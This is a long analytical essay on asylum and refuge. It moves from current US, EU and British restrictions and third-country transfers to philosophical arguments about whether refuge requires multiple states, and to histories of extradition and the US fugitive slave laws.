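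The administration replies that asylum is discretionary. It argues that if the president has decided to grant none, applications are futile and hearing them "elevates empty procedures over substance". The D.C. Circuit accepted that officials may refuse asylum even to a refugee who qualifies, but held that they must decide case by case. The futility argument is also weakened because the proclamation cut off *withholding of removal*, the American version of Article 33, which officials must grant to anyone who qualifies.

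The ban stayed in force during the lawsuit. On 13 November the Supreme Court agreed to review the ban, and will probably decide by the end of June 2027 (Macagnone, *Trump’s ‘invasion’ asylum ban to face justices*, 2026). Macagnone points out that even if the refugees win, the administration could go back to metering. Anyone officers turned away at an official post could then get a hearing only by crossing illegally somewhere else. The challengers in *Al Otro Lado* had warned of this incentive, but Alito thought they overstated it because illegal entry is dangerous and a crime.

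The administration credits its policy with "dramatic" falls in illegal crossings. American border agents caught about 250,000 people crossing from Mexico in December 2023, about 47,000 in December 2024 and about 7,000 in March 2025. So most of the fall came before the proclamation, after Mexico stepped up enforcement and President Biden imposed his own asylum limits. These numbers support the claim that restriction reduces crossings, but they do not show how many of the people who stayed away were in danger.

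Under the EU's Pact on Migration and Asylum, a set of laws that began to apply in June 2026, officials at the external border screen people who arrive irregularly. They then put many claimants, including most from countries whose nationals succeed in at most a fifth of cases, through a border procedure of up to twelve weeks. Claimants in this procedure are physically in the EU, but the law treats them as not having entered. Unlike people under the American proclamation, they get a hearing.

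### Safe third countries

A *safe third country* is a country other than the refugee's own to which the government she has asked for asylum says she can go instead. Governments argue that the Convention forbids returning her to danger but gives her no right to choose which country protects her. UNHCR's conditions are that she can have her claim heard there, can live decently, and will not be sent on to her persecutors.

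The argument for sending asylum seekers to a third country depends on how that country treats them. Since the 1990s, EU members have applied a rule that normally makes the state a person enters first responsible for her claim. Belgium used this rule to send an Afghan interpreter back to Greece, where the police detained him in filthy conditions and then left him to live on the street. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found that both countries had violated Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, Belgium because it should have known what would happen to him in Greece.

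The EU's Pact on Migration and Asylum mostly keeps the rule that the member state a claimant first enters is responsible for the claim. It also requires other members to help states under pressure by taking some claimants, paying, or sending staff and equipment. This is one of the few working attempts to divide a joint duty among named governments, though a member can pay instead of taking any claimants.

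The EU also loosened its test for sending asylum seekers to countries outside the Union. Until 2026 a claimant needed some connection with the third country, such as relatives or earlier residence. Under rules adopted early that year, it can be enough that she passed through the country, or that there is an agreement between governments, even if she has never been there. The agreement ground does not apply to unaccompanied children. The older justification for the safe third country rule was that the refugee could have asked for protection on her way. That cannot apply to a country she never visited, so the case for sending her there depends entirely on whether she would be safe.

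### Transfers to countries that agree to take people

Australia was the first country to test this idea on a large scale. From July 2013 it sent people who came by boat to Nauru or Papua New Guinea and promised that none of them would ever settle in Australia. Its navy also turned boats back. More than 20,000 people arrived by boat in 2013 and about 160 in 2014. The two policies ran together, so their effects are hard to separate, but turning boats back probably mattered more because the islands soon reached capacity. Australia transferred just over 3,000 people, and more than 1,000 of them eventually settled in the United States, which had no part in the original plan.

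Britain tried to copy the scheme with Rwanda. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled it unlawful because Rwanda was likely to send refugees back to the countries they had fled. Parliament responded by passing an act that declared Rwanda safe. A new government dropped the plan in July 2024. By then it had cost about £700 million, and four people had gone to Rwanda, all voluntarily.

The United States now does this on a much larger scale, through two separate practices. The first applies to asylum seekers whose claims nobody in the United States has decided. The government has signed agreements for other countries to hear those claims instead. Law360's *Asylum-Seekers Win Class Cert. For Third-Country Challenge* reports that a federal judge allowed a class action against these transfers to proceed in September 2026. The second practice applies to people who already have a final removal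 order. Some of them have won withholding of removal, which protects them only from being sent to particular countries.

Officials claim to have deported at least 25,000 people to third countries, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Supreme Court Hears Third-Country Deportation Case* (2026). They call this essential for removing people, some with serious criminal records, who cannot be sent home because their own countries will not take them or a judge has forbidden it.

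As Rahman explains in *What the Supreme Court has said about third-country deportations* (2026), guidance from March 2025 lets officials deport people to a third country without further steps if that country has promised not to persecute or torture them and the State Department believes the promise. Otherwise, officials tell the person where he is going but do not ask whether he is afraid to go there, so he has to raise any fear himself.

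In September 2026 three appeals judges ruled unanimously that deportees must get effective notice and a real chance to object. They also doubted that any country could guarantee the safety of everyone deported there. In *Chahal*, the European judges had not trusted such a promise even for one named man. The Supreme Court let the policy continue without ruling on whether it is lawful, and scheduled argument for 9 December. The administration argues there that federal judges have almost no role in policing such removals.

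Moussa Diawara had lived in the United States for about 25 years, and an immigration judge, in the only court to hear his case, had forbidden his return to Mali. American officials sent him to Ghana. He says officials there put him on a flight to Mali within five days. The Department of Homeland Security replied that Ghana had given assurances of his safety, and questioned whether his fears were credible. If his account is right, this was indirect return, which UNHCR interprets Article 33 to forbid.

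European governments have now permitted something similar. The European Parliament approved new return rules in June 2026, according to AFP's *EU lawmakers approve ‘return hubs’ migration reform* (2026), and the member states followed on 1 October. The rules allow "return hubs", centres in non-EU countries for people whom a member state has ordered to leave. In The Brussels Times' *EU fast-tracks return rules amid sharp rise in migration expulsions* (2026), the Irish justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, gives as the reason that about two in three people ordered to leave the EU do not go. The hubs are meant for people without a right to stay, not for refugees, but the two new rules together risk sending refugees there. A government could reject a refugee's claim because some third country is supposedly safe, without deciding whether she is a refugee, and then order her to leave.

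### British reforms and proposals to rewrite the Convention

Britain has no land border with the countries most refugees flee, and visa requirements and fines on airlines keep most of them off planes. Many come in small boats instead, and about 41,000 people arrived that way in 2025. A pilot agreement that began in August 2025 let Britain return some of them to France in exchange for admitting an equal number of people from France who had not tried to cross.

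In November 2025 the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced changes meant to make Britain less attractive to asylum seekers. Refugees would get protection for 30 months at a time, and most would wait 20 years for permanent residence instead of five. She modelled the changes on Denmark's rules. Denmark received only about 2,300 asylum claims in 2024, partly because people could easily go to Germany or Sweden instead. If Germany adopted the same rules, neither country could expect the same result.

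Some politicians want to change or suspend the Refugee Convention. In September 2025 American officials proposed a new framework at the UN General Assembly. Refugees would have to claim asylum in the first country they entered, protection would be temporary, and the host government would decide when they could go home. In Britain the Reform party proposed suspending the Convention's effect for five years. Any state may ask for a revision or leave the Convention with a year's notice, but leaving would not release it from the Convention against Torture or from any duties it has under customary international law.

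Temporary protection would be a smaller change than it sounds, since refugee status can already end when the danger has passed. A first-country rule would change much more. It would make one state responsible for each refugee, which present law does not do, but that state would nearly always be a neighbour of the country the refugee fled, however poor or crowded. It would also remove the pressure on distant states to help.

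People who want more protection are also dissatisfied with the Convention. Kapila (2026), in *After 75 years, the global refugee system is mostly about getting lucky*, thinks it is no longer enough. UNHCR would rather defend the text than reopen it. In July 2026 it launched a campaign for governments to renew their commitment before a global forum in 2027, according to *75 years later, the promise to protect refugees faces its greatest test* (UN News, 2026).

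### The governments' case

Governments have real reasons for these measures. Roughly half of first decisions on asylum in the EU in 2024 were refusals, and people who are refused often stay for years, which gives others a reason to try. A refusal does not prove abuse, since an honest claimant may be fleeing something the law does not cover. But an asylum system will lose public support if governments cannot enforce its decisions. Faster hearings and effective returns address this problem directly, but visas, blocked boats and closed crossings do not, because they stop people with strong claims as well as those with weak ones.

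Supporters of restriction also argue that voters who believe the government controls the border will accept refugees it has chosen. Australia did take in an extra 12,000 people from the Syrian and Iraqi conflicts after it stopped asylum seekers from arriving by boat. But while the United States closed its border to asylum seekers, it also cut its ceiling for resettled refugees to 7,500 for the year to September 2026, the lowest on record.

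The argument that Australia's policy prevents deaths at sea is harder to answer. More than 1,000 people drowned trying to reach Australia between 2008 and 2013, and almost none have since. Opponents of the policy have to explain what else would have prevented the drownings. But most of the people it deterred still needed protection. Many stayed in Indonesia or Malaysia, neither of which has joined the Convention. In the same year that Australia closed the dangerous sea route, 2014, it also closed a safe one by ending resettlement for refugees who had newly registered with UNHCR in Indonesia.

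In their 2017 book *Refuge*, Alexander Betts and Paul Collier argue that rich countries should fund jobs and schools in the countries next to a crisis, where most refugees are and where the money buys far more. They are right about where to spend the money. But "protection nearer home" is a weak reason for turning refugees away, because it is what already happens, and donors have not come close to paying for it.

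A neighbouring country may also be too close to be safe. Juan Carlos Arce, a Nicaraguan human rights lawyer, fled on foot to Costa Rica in 2018 and received asylum there. After attackers assaulted and killed exiled opponents of the Nicaraguan government in Costa Rica, he moved to Spain under a UN resettlement programme, as he told Keaten and Brito in *6 refugees speak out as UN-backed treaty to help people fleeing war* (2026). A strict first-country rule would have kept him in Costa Rica, within reach of the people he fled.

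### When many states restrict at once

One country's restrictions may do refugees limited harm if other countries stay open. Suppose a refugee can reach ten states, each with a 30 per cent chance of admitting her. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one admits her is about 97 per cent. If all ten copy a single decision, her chance is 30 per cent, the same as if there were only one state.

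Real governments fall somewhere in between, but they have reasons to adopt similar policies. They borrow one another's laws, as Britain did from Australia and Denmark. A state that stays open also receives people whom others turn away, and its voters may then demand the same restrictions. Governments already feared this in 1938, before it had happened.

Border closures spread along the Balkan route within months. In September 2015 Hungary finished a fence along its border with Serbia, so people heading for Germany went through Croatia. In October Hungary closed the Croatian border too, and they went through Slovenia. In February 2016 Austria capped asylum claims at its southern border. Slovenia, expecting to be left with the people Austria refused, announced that it would stop letting people through from 9 March. Croatia, Serbia and Macedonia followed within a day, leaving about 50,000 people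 stranded in Greece.

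## What institutional refuge presupposes

Edward Gibbon thought that Europeans owed part of their liberty to living under many governments. In the first volume of his history of the Roman Empire, published in 1776, he wrote that a modern tyrant's enemy could escape "the narrow limits of his dominions" and easily find a secure refuge, a new fortune, the freedom to complain and perhaps the means of revenge. The Roman Empire "filled the world", so once it fell to a single ruler, it became "a safe and dreary prison for his enemies", who could hope for none of this.

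The Roman empire did not fill the whole world, and Gibbon described what lay outside it. An exile would first have to cross a vast extent of sea and land without being caught. Beyond the frontier he would find the ocean, deserts, hostile tribes whose language he did not speak, and dependent kings who would gladly hand him over to win the emperor's protection. Under Tiberius, one Roman knight set out for Parthia, the rival empire to the east, but was caught at the straits of Sicily. Tiberius saw so little danger of others following that he did not punish the knight.

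Gibbon exaggerated, since Parthia sheltered some of Rome's enemies. About twenty years after Nero's death, it supported a man who claimed to be Nero and gave him up only reluctantly. But Gibbon's list is a good guide to what refuge requires, because each place on it fails as a refuge for a different reason. A desert has no government to protect anyone, a dependent king cannot refuse the emperor, and a hostile tribe does not want the exile.

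### Five conditions of refuge

A person fleeing one authority can find refuge with another only if:

1. a second authority holds territory that the persecutor does not control;
2. that authority may refuse to surrender the person;
3. it is willing to admit them;
4. they can leave and reach it;
5. it can protect them there.

Refuge is *institutional* when an authority backs it and can offer papers, lawful work and permission to walk down the street. People sometimes survive without it. About 7,000 Jews went into hiding in Berlin during the Second World War, and roughly 1,700 of them survived the war, but the people who hid them could not give them any of these things.

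**Separate territory.** A refuge inside the persecutor's territory lasts only as long as the persecutor allows. Fugitives in ancient Greece could claim protection at certain temples and altars. As the legal scholar Matthew Price recounts in *Recovering Asylum's Political Roots* (2010), the Romans curtailed this after they took over Greece. In 22 CE the Senate told the temples to prove their legal right to grant asylum, and most lost it because they could not. The Senate acted because debtors and criminals were crowding into the sanctuaries, but the temples could not have resisted even if its reason had been worse. An embassy is somewhat safer because other governments care how a host treats it. Haya de la Torre still had to live in the Colombian embassy for five years, until Peru let him leave in 1954.

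Institutional refuge presupposes a host that is free to refuse to hand a fugitive over. Pacytes led a failed revolt against the Persian king Cyrus and fled to the Greek city of Cyme. The Cymeans were afraid of offending the gods by giving him up and of angering the Persians by protecting him, so they sent him to Mytilene, which agreed to sell him to Persia. The Cymeans then took him by ship to Chios, where the citizens dragged him from Athena's shrine and handed him over in exchange for land. Price thinks this was more typical than the brave refusals in Greek drama, since leaders usually avoided protecting anyone who might bring trouble.

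A modern state can be in the same position. After its defeat in 1940, the French government still administered the south of the country, where many German refugees were living. But the armistice obliged it to surrender any German whom Berlin named. Early in 1941 it handed over Rudolf Breitscheid and Rudolf Hilferding, two leading Social Democrats, and both died in German custody. (States also give up this freedom by choice, as American states and EU members largely have towards one another.)

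Refuge requires a state that is willing to admit people. In 1938 Canada had plenty of territory and could have refused any German demand to return people, but it was no use to most Jewish refugees because it wanted only experienced farmers with money.

**Refuge requires a way out.** About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961. West Germany treated them as its own citizens, so they had a willing and capable protector next door. Then East Germany built the Berlin Wall. West Germany was still willing to take people, but few could get there, and at least 140 people died at the Wall. The receiving side can also block the way. According to Price, Athens put a police post near the Acropolis to catch "undesirable suppliants" before they reached the altars. Britain did much the same when it posted immigration officers at Prague airport.

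Institutional refuge presupposes that the host state effectively protects refugees from their persecutors. This protection is a matter of degree, because no state can guarantee a refugee's life. Mexico admitted Leon Trotsky in 1937, when hardly any other country would, and he lived in a guarded house in Mexico City, but a Soviet agent killed him there in August 1940. The condition fails completely where the host's police cannot or will not stop the persecutor's agents.

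Of these conditions, only separate territory and the freedom to refuse strictly require more than one authority. Having many authorities does not guarantee the other three, as the experience of refugees in 1938 showed.

### Thirty-two decisions or one

The earlier example of ten states showed that a refugee's chances are better when governments decide separately. This is true even if each of them is very unlikely to admit her. Suppose that 32 states, as many as met at Évian, each have a 5 per cent chance of admitting a particular woman. Each refuses her with probability 0.95. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all 32 refuse is 0.95 multiplied by itself 32 times, or about 0.19. So the chance that at least one admits her is

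1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81.

If the states all follow a single decision, her chance stays at 5 per cent.

A refugee receives 1.6 offers on average whether states decide independently or a single decision covers them all. With a single decision, one refugee in twenty gets 32 offers and can use only one, while the other nineteen get none. Independent decisions spread the same number of offers over far more people.

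Most real cases fall between these extremes. If the 32 states form eight blocs whose members always decide alike, her chance is about 34 per cent, and with four blocs it is about 19 per cent. A world could therefore keep all its states and lose most of the benefit of having so many.

The calculation also assumes that she can apply everywhere. If she can reach only three of the states, her chance is 14 per cent, even if they decide independently. States can also reach the same answer without consulting one another because they want the same people, and Évian was closer to this than to the first example. Suppose that a fifth of refugees are young farmers with savings, that each state gives them a 25 per cent chance of admission, and that no state admits anybody else. Each state still admits 5 per cent of refugees overall and decides separately, but four refugees in five have no chance.

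The arithmetic shows that having many governments better protects a person against any one government's error or prejudice, provided the others do not share it. It does not prove that many governments will shelter more people than one, because a single authority could match the 81 per cent by being about sixteen times as generous as each of the 32 states.

### Condemning a persecutor or replacing lost protection

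Whether asylum could exist without a second state depends partly on what asylum is for. In *Persecution Complex* (2006), Price argues that granting asylum is a political act, in which a state shelters someone whom another state's agents have wrongfully harmed and thereby condemns that state. He contrasts this with the humanitarian view, on which asylum should go to anyone who needs protection from serious harm, whether from a police force, a civil war or a famine.

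Price thinks people fleeing war or famine deserve help, which other states can give by sending aid, sheltering them temporarily, resettling them or even intervening by force. Asylum differs from temporary shelter because it offers membership of a new political community. He thinks the humanitarian account confuses a need for membership with a need for protection. He also insists that his theory does not excuse the restrictions governments were then adopting, and he wants much of current policy to be more liberal.

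Price argues that asylum began as a defence against extradition, and that this defence always required a judgment about the state demanding the fugitive. Price is replying to critics who have often called the persecution requirement a Cold War invention designed to embarrass the Soviet Union. In Aeschylus's *The Suppliants*, the daughters of Danaos flee a forced marriage and ask the king of Argos for protection. He asks them to show that the laws of their own country give their pursuers no power over them. When most borders were open, only people facing extradition needed asylum, because others could enter as ordinary migrants. Once states closed their borders, refusing entry could have the same result as extradition, so asylum came to cover persecuted people in general.

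The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius developed the older rule into a theory in 1625. He argued that states had to extradite or punish fugitives, except those who suffered from "undeserved enmity". Grotius had a personal interest in this exception, since he had escaped from a Dutch prison and taken refuge in France. Later in the century, Samuel von Pufendorf objected that letting states judge one another's punishments would give almost any of them an excuse for war. He treated asylum as a kind of hospitality, which a state could reserve for "industrious or wealthy" strangers.

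Pufendorf's worry was reasonable, but Price points out that under Pufendorf's alternative, a persecuted person who has nothing to offer the host loses her claim. A strength of the political view is that it bases her claim on what her own government has done to her, not on her usefulness.

The political theorist Andrew Shacknove took nearly the opposite position in 1985. He argued that citizens owe their state allegiance because it protects them, and that persecution is only one way this bond can break. A state that lets its people starve may have broken it as completely as one that imprisons them. For Shacknove, a refugee is someone whose government does not protect her basic needs, who can turn only to the international community, and whom international help can reach. She does not have to cross a border. A journalist hiding near the border may be in as much danger as a colleague who has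 crossed it.

Most of the debate that followed was about persecution. *Against the Alienage Condition for Refugeehood* (2020) defends Shacknove's other claim, that being outside one's country should not be a requirement for refugee status. Defenders of the Convention's definition can reply that, in practice, other governments can seldom protect someone where her own government controls the police and the prisons. Shacknove allows for this by counting someone as a refugee only if help can reach her. His definition includes many people whom the Convention leaves out, but it does not solve the problem of reaching people whose government is determined to keep help away.

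If there were only one government in the world, then on Price's view nobody could have asylum from it, because no other state could condemn it and there would be no other political community to join. A court might rule that officials had acted wrongly, but it would be a court of the same government. On Shacknove's view, there would still be people who had lost their protection, but the government could help them where they lived, since moving them was never essential. It might do so better than anyone can today, because no local ruler could turn its relief convoys back at a border.

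The two views differ most about harm that comes from a provincial governor, a militia or a famine. If the world government itself were persecuting someone, Shacknove's account would be as little help as Price's, because it relies on somebody else to step in when a person's own government fails her, and there would be nobody else to do so.

### Whether separate states create refugees

Gibbon saw separate states as the solution, but Emma Haddad (2008) sees them as part of the cause. She argues that refugees are an "inevitable, if unanticipated, result of erecting political borders". According to Adrian Favell's review of her book, *The Refugee in International Society* (2009), she reasons that states divide humanity into territories and give people rights as citizens of one of them, so some people always end up on the wrong side of a border or without anyone to guarantee their rights. She does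 not want to abolish states, and thinks they can also solve the problem if they accept that they should restore a protective tie between displaced people and some state.

The claim that asylum needs more than one sovereign is partly true by definition. Without borders, nobody could be outside her own country, so nobody would be a refugee. Removing borders would not by itself make anyone safer, as the many people displaced inside their own countries show.

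Haddad's thesis is more interesting as a claim about causes, and the best evidence for it comes from Europe after the First World War. Hannah Arendt, who fled Germany in 1933, describes this period in *The Decline of the Nation-State*, a chapter of *The Origins of Totalitarianism*. The peace treaties replaced empires with new states, each built around a leading nationality. About 30 per cent of their roughly 100 million inhabitants were officially minorities, whom special treaties were meant to protect. Governments also found they could get rid of people by cancelling their citizenship, as the Soviet government did to about one and a half million Russians. Neighbouring states did not want stateless people either, and their police smuggled them back and forth across borders at night.

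The existence of other states makes it easier for governments to expel people, as well as for people to escape. But a government with nowhere to send an unwanted minority will not necessarily tolerate it. Nazi Germany spent years driving Jews abroad, then banned their emigration and murdered most of those who remained.

Arendt also explains why asylum failed these people. It had worked well enough in the nineteenth century as an informal practice for a few exceptional cases, but it could not cope with millions. It was also meant for people persecuted for what they had done or believed, while most of the new refugees had simply been born into the wrong race or class. During the war, the American government offered asylum to German refugees threatened by the surrender clause in the French armistice, provided they could prove they had acted against the Nazis. Very few could, and those who could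 were not the people in most danger.

She overstates her case when she writes that the right of asylum appears in no constitution or international agreement. Latin American states had been making treaties on asylum for decades, and West Germany's 1949 constitution gave a right of asylum to the politically persecuted. But the Latin American treaties did not help stateless people in Europe, such as Armenians in France.

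For Arendt, what was unprecedented was "not the loss of a home but the impossibility of finding a new one". Organised states now covered the earth, and each admitted people on its own terms, so a person expelled from one had no place in any other. She thought overpopulation had almost nothing to do with it. She writes that losing one's home and political status could amount to expulsion from humanity altogether only in a "completely organized humanity". The world she was describing had dozens of separate, sovereign governments, but for the stateless they might as well have been one, because they all refused to admit them.

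She did not think a world government would help. In her view, modern governments tend to treat whatever is good for the whole as right, and extending the whole to all of mankind does not protect its parts. She could imagine humanity deciding "quite democratically", by majority vote, that it would be better off without some of its members. She meant this as a warning and did not estimate how likely it was, but she had seen governments with large popular followings do something similar on a smaller scale.

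### Somin's argument against a world state

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), Immanuel Kant thought in 1795 that laws lose their force as a government's range grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He still regarded a world republic as the ideal, but accepted a federation of free states in which strangers would have a right to visit other countries but not to settle there. A country could turn a visitor away only if this would not destroy him, which is close to the modern duty of non-refoulement. In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), the historian Campbell Craig restates Kant's fear in terms of escape. Citizens may be able to flee an ordinary tyranny, and other states may overthrow it, but rebels against a world tyranny would have nowhere to hide and no outside support.

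The law professor Ilya Somin has developed this into a general argument, most fully in an essay for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank. He favours a strong presumption of open borders and is not a nationalist. He values what he calls foot voting, choosing a government by moving to the place it governs. One ballot almost never changes an election, so most voters have little reason to learn much about politics. Someone who moves decides which laws she will live under, so she has good reason to learn about them first. A world government, which Somin calls "a regime with no exit" in a post for Reason, would take this choice away.

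Much of Somin's essay is about governments competing for businesses and taxpayers, which has little to do with refuge. His argument matters far more for someone a world state wants to torture than for someone it taxes too heavily, who would be inconvenienced by no longer being able to move elsewhere.

The best reply from defenders of a world state is that it would allow free movement between its provinces, so nobody would need a visa and no ship like the *St. Louis* would have to turn back. Most refugees today are fleeing a national government or a war within one country. Under a world state those countries would be provinces, and a Rohingya family could move to a safer one.

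Somin grants that a world state might open borders that nations now keep closed. But he points out that many governments restrict movement inside their own territory, and a world government might copy them. The Soviet Union, for example, required internal passports and residence permits. He also thinks states could make migration much easier without merging.

Even complete freedom of movement would protect people only from local persecutors. Under Roman law in the reign of Antoninus Pius, a slave who fled a cruel master could take refuge at the emperor's statue. The governor then had to investigate, and if he found brutality he ordered the slave's sale to someone else. This protection worked, as far as it did, because the emperor had power over the master. Neither the statue nor a move from Gaul to Egypt would have protected a senator whom the emperor wanted dead.

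Another reply is that people could vote instead of leaving. Somin answers that a world democracy might not stay democratic, and that democracies also adopt terrible policies. Voting is also less useful to refugees because they often belong to small, unpopular groups. Defenders of a world democracy could cite James Madison, who argued in 1787 that a large republic is safer for minorities than a small one, since no single faction is likely to form a majority. No religion or nationality has a majority of the world's population, so a group that can persecute its neighbours at home would need allies across the globe. This would probably protect the large minorities that are in danger today. It would do less for people who are unpopular nearly everywhere, such as the Roma, or for a dissident with no group behind her.

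Craig reports two more replies, from theorists of international relations. Daniel Deudney argues that rulers justify repression by pointing to foreign enemies, and that a world government would have none. He may be right about conscription and military budgets, but rulers can also find enemies at home. In Gibbon's account, the emperor Commodus turned on the Senate after an assassin ran at him with a sword, shouting that the Senate had sent it. Commodus's own sister had organised the plot. He began to treat wealth, virtue and distinction as signs of treason.

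Alexander Wendt suggests that a world state could be decentralised, stopping its members from fighting wars but leaving them their own politics. How much refuge would survive depends on what a member could refuse. If Norway could decline to hand over a fugitive the world government wanted, some of today's protection would remain, but the world government would lack final authority on at least that question. Somin doubts that such limits would last. Central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, often during crises.

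### How likely a world dictatorship is, and how long it might last

To show how small risks build up, Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship in any year. He puts the chance of this happening within a century at 37 per cent, but that is the chance that the democracy survives all hundred years (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The chance of dictatorship is about 63 per cent, so he understates his own argument.

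The result depends heavily on the 1 per cent figure, which is only an illustration. At a tenth of that risk, the chance of dictatorship over a century is under 10 per cent. Somin suspects the real risk would be higher than 1 per cent, because much of the world's population has little experience of stable democracy.

A fair comparison has to apply the same risk to separate states. If each of 193 democracies had an independent 1 per cent annual risk of becoming a dictatorship, the chance that at least one would fall in a given year would be about 86 per cent. A world of many states will therefore nearly always contain dictatorships and people who need to flee them, whereas a world state with the same annual risk would have a 37 per cent chance of going a century without dictatorship. But separate states are extremely unlikely to all fall together and leave people nowhere to go.

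The more important question may be how long a dictatorship lasts once it has begun. Suppose a world democracy has the same 1 per cent yearly risk of becoming a dictatorship, and a world dictatorship has a 2 per cent chance of ending each year and so lasts fifty years on average. In the long run, the world would spend about a third of its time under dictatorship. If dictatorships lasted a thousand years on average, the share would be 91 per cent.

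Somin gives reasons to expect a world dictatorship to last a long time. Rival states destroyed Nazi Germany, and the example of freer societies helped bring down communism in eastern Europe, but a world dictatorship would face neither threat. Following the economist Bryan Caplan, he adds that better surveillance could help it prevent revolts and that it could screen future leaders for loyalty.

Rival states also affect people who never leave their own, sometimes for the worse. A reviewer of Somin's book for the Institute of Economic Affairs (2021) points out that emigration can remove the people and resources a country needs to change its regime, which may leave those who stay less free. This probably happens in some countries, but in East Germany in 1989, the departure of thousands of people through Hungary and Czechoslovakia encouraged those who stayed to protest. Even if emigration does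 more harm than good to those who stay, that is no reason to send a persecuted person back.

In a chapter he quoted on Econlib in 2008, Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admitted this was guesswork and said he had never lost a night's sleep over it. But he thought fear of other disasters could lead countries to create such a government, and wrote that they should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat".

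The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö weighs the dangers differently. He thinks that global heating, nuclear war or engineered viruses could threaten humanity's existence, and that a despotic world government may save us if other efforts to stop the heating fail. Global democracy would remain the long-term goal. If he is right that the alternative could be extinction, losing the possibility of exile might be justified. Somin answers that a few major powers can deal with most global problems by agreement, as governments did in 1987 to protect the ozone layer. That treaty is encouraging, but cutting carbon emissions has proved much harder.

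Tännsjö says his world government need not threaten existing national democracies, though it would deprive them of their sovereignty. Such a democracy might still have its own parliament, police and courts, and its voters might be eager to shelter someone fleeing the despot. But if the despot demanded the fugitive's return, the democracy would have no right to refuse.

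## When jurisdictions agree to return each other's fugitives

A government can give up its right to refuse a fugitive's return while keeping its territory, courts and police. American states did this when they ratified the Constitution, and EU members have largely done so since 2004. In the 1970s, several South American governments kept the legal right to refuse, but their security services helped one another seize exiles.

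### Extradition and the political offence exception

International law does not oblige a state to extradite anyone unless it has agreed to, so governments make treaties. Typically one government asks for a named person, a court in the other country checks that the treaty covers the alleged crime, and a minister makes the final decision. Most treaties contain two safeguards. *Dual criminality* means the conduct must be a crime in both countries. *Speciality* means the requesting state may try the person only for the offences they were extradited for.

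Rulers once used these agreements mainly to recover rebels and conspirators, and cared less about thieves. Belgium reversed these priorities in 1833. In its memorandum introducing the bill, the Chambre des Représentants' *Exposé des motifs accompagnant le Projet de Loi relatif aux extraditions*, the government argued that a country with powerful neighbours and long, easily crossed frontiers needed extradition to avoid becoming a refuge for criminals. But the resulting *Loi sur les extraditions* allowed extradition only under treaties that barred the other state from trying the person for an earlier political offence or anything connected with one. Other countries adopted similar rules. Britain did so in its first Extradition Act in 1870, according to American Foreign Relations' *International extradition and interstate rendition*.

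Belgium was created by a revolution in 1830, and many liberals of the time thought that people sometimes had a right to rebel. There were also practical reasons for the exception for political offences. A government is unlikely to give its enemies a fair trial, and a state that hands rebels over takes a side in someone else's conflict. If the rebels win, that state may also have to deal with them as a government.

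The exception soon acquired limits. After France accused two men in Belgium of trying to blow up Napoleon III's train, the Belgians amended their law in 1856 so that murdering a foreign head of government no longer counted as political. In 1891 English judges refused to surrender Angelo Castioni, who had shot a member of a Swiss canton's government during an uprising, but three years later they surrendered Théodule Meunier, an anarchist wanted for bombings in Paris. They reasoned that the exception was for parties competing to govern a state, whereas anarchists were enemies of all governments. So the exception was least useful to people the host government also saw as a threat.

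### Fugitive slaves in the United States

Before the Civil War, each American state decided whether to allow slavery, but a free state could not lawfully shelter people who had escaped from a slave state. The Constitution required that they "be delivered up on Claim" of the slaveholder. Under a 1793 Act of Congress, a slaveholder or his agent could seize someone, take them before a federal judge or local magistrate, and obtain a certificate to remove them. A sworn statement from the slaveholder's home state could be enough proof, and the Act did not provide for a jury.

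Kidnappers could use such a loose procedure to carry off free Black people, and several northern states passed "personal liberty laws" to prevent this. Pennsylvania made it a crime to remove someone without following its own stricter process. In 1837 Edward Prigg and three other men took Margaret Morgan and her children from Pennsylvania to Maryland without a certificate, although at least one of the children had been born in Pennsylvania. A Pennsylvania court convicted Prigg of kidnapping.

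In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), the US Supreme Court overturned Prigg's conviction. Justice Joseph Story wrote that slaveholders had a constitutional right to recover fugitives, which no state could obstruct, but that states did not have to help enforce it. Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and others then forbade their officials to take part or to hold fugitives in state jails. This was an obstacle to slaveholders because a state often had only one or two federal courts, as Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Fugitive Slave Act of 1850* points out.

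Congress responded in September 1850 with a much harsher law. Federal courts could now appoint commissioners to hear cases in towns without a federal judge. The accused person could not testify, and marshals could order bystanders to help catch fugitives. According to Last Best Hope of Earth's *The Fugitive Slave* (2016), a commissioner earned $10 for returning someone to slavery and $5 for setting them free. Supporters said the fee for a return was higher because it involved more paperwork.

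Historians often cite 332 fugitive cases in the following decade, a figure from Stanley Campbell's 1970 book *The Slave Catchers*. Dickinson College's *After 1850* explains that this is a count of people, not cases, and that it includes people whom slave catchers seized without using the 1850 law at all. Of those who did get a hearing, Campbell found that about four in five went back to slavery. Slaveholders reported roughly 1,000 escapes to the 1850 census for the previous year and 800 to the next one, so the number returned from the North was fairly small. (Many others never got that far, because pursuers caught them in the South.)

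Wingert's *Fugitive Slave Renditions and the Proslavery Crisis of Confidence* uses a new database of cases to argue that commissioners often paid more attention to their local communities than to slaveholders. Despite the apparent conflict, this and Campbell's figure of four in five can both be true if slaveholders mostly brought cases they expected to win. In Boston in 1854, the federal government needed hundreds of soldiers to march one man, Anthony Burns, to the ship that took him back to Virginia, and no slaveholder recovered anyone from Massachusetts after that.

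A northern state could make returns slow and expensive, but it could not lawfully refuse them. Wisconsin's highest court declared the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 unconstitutional and freed a man who had helped a fugitive escape, but the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in 1859.

Canada could refuse to return people who had escaped slavery, because Britain had abolished slavery there and its 1842 extradition treaty with the United States covered crimes such as murder and robbery but not escape from slavery. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 gave people who had lived safely in northern cities for years a reason to move again, and contemporaries thought that about 3,000 crossed the border within three months. Estimates of the number of fugitives in Canada by 1860 run as high as 40,000, which is probably far too many. The historian Michael Wayne worked through the handwritten returns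 of the 1861 census and estimated that only about 23,000 Black people lived in what is now Ontario, many of whom were born in Canada or had already been free in the United States.

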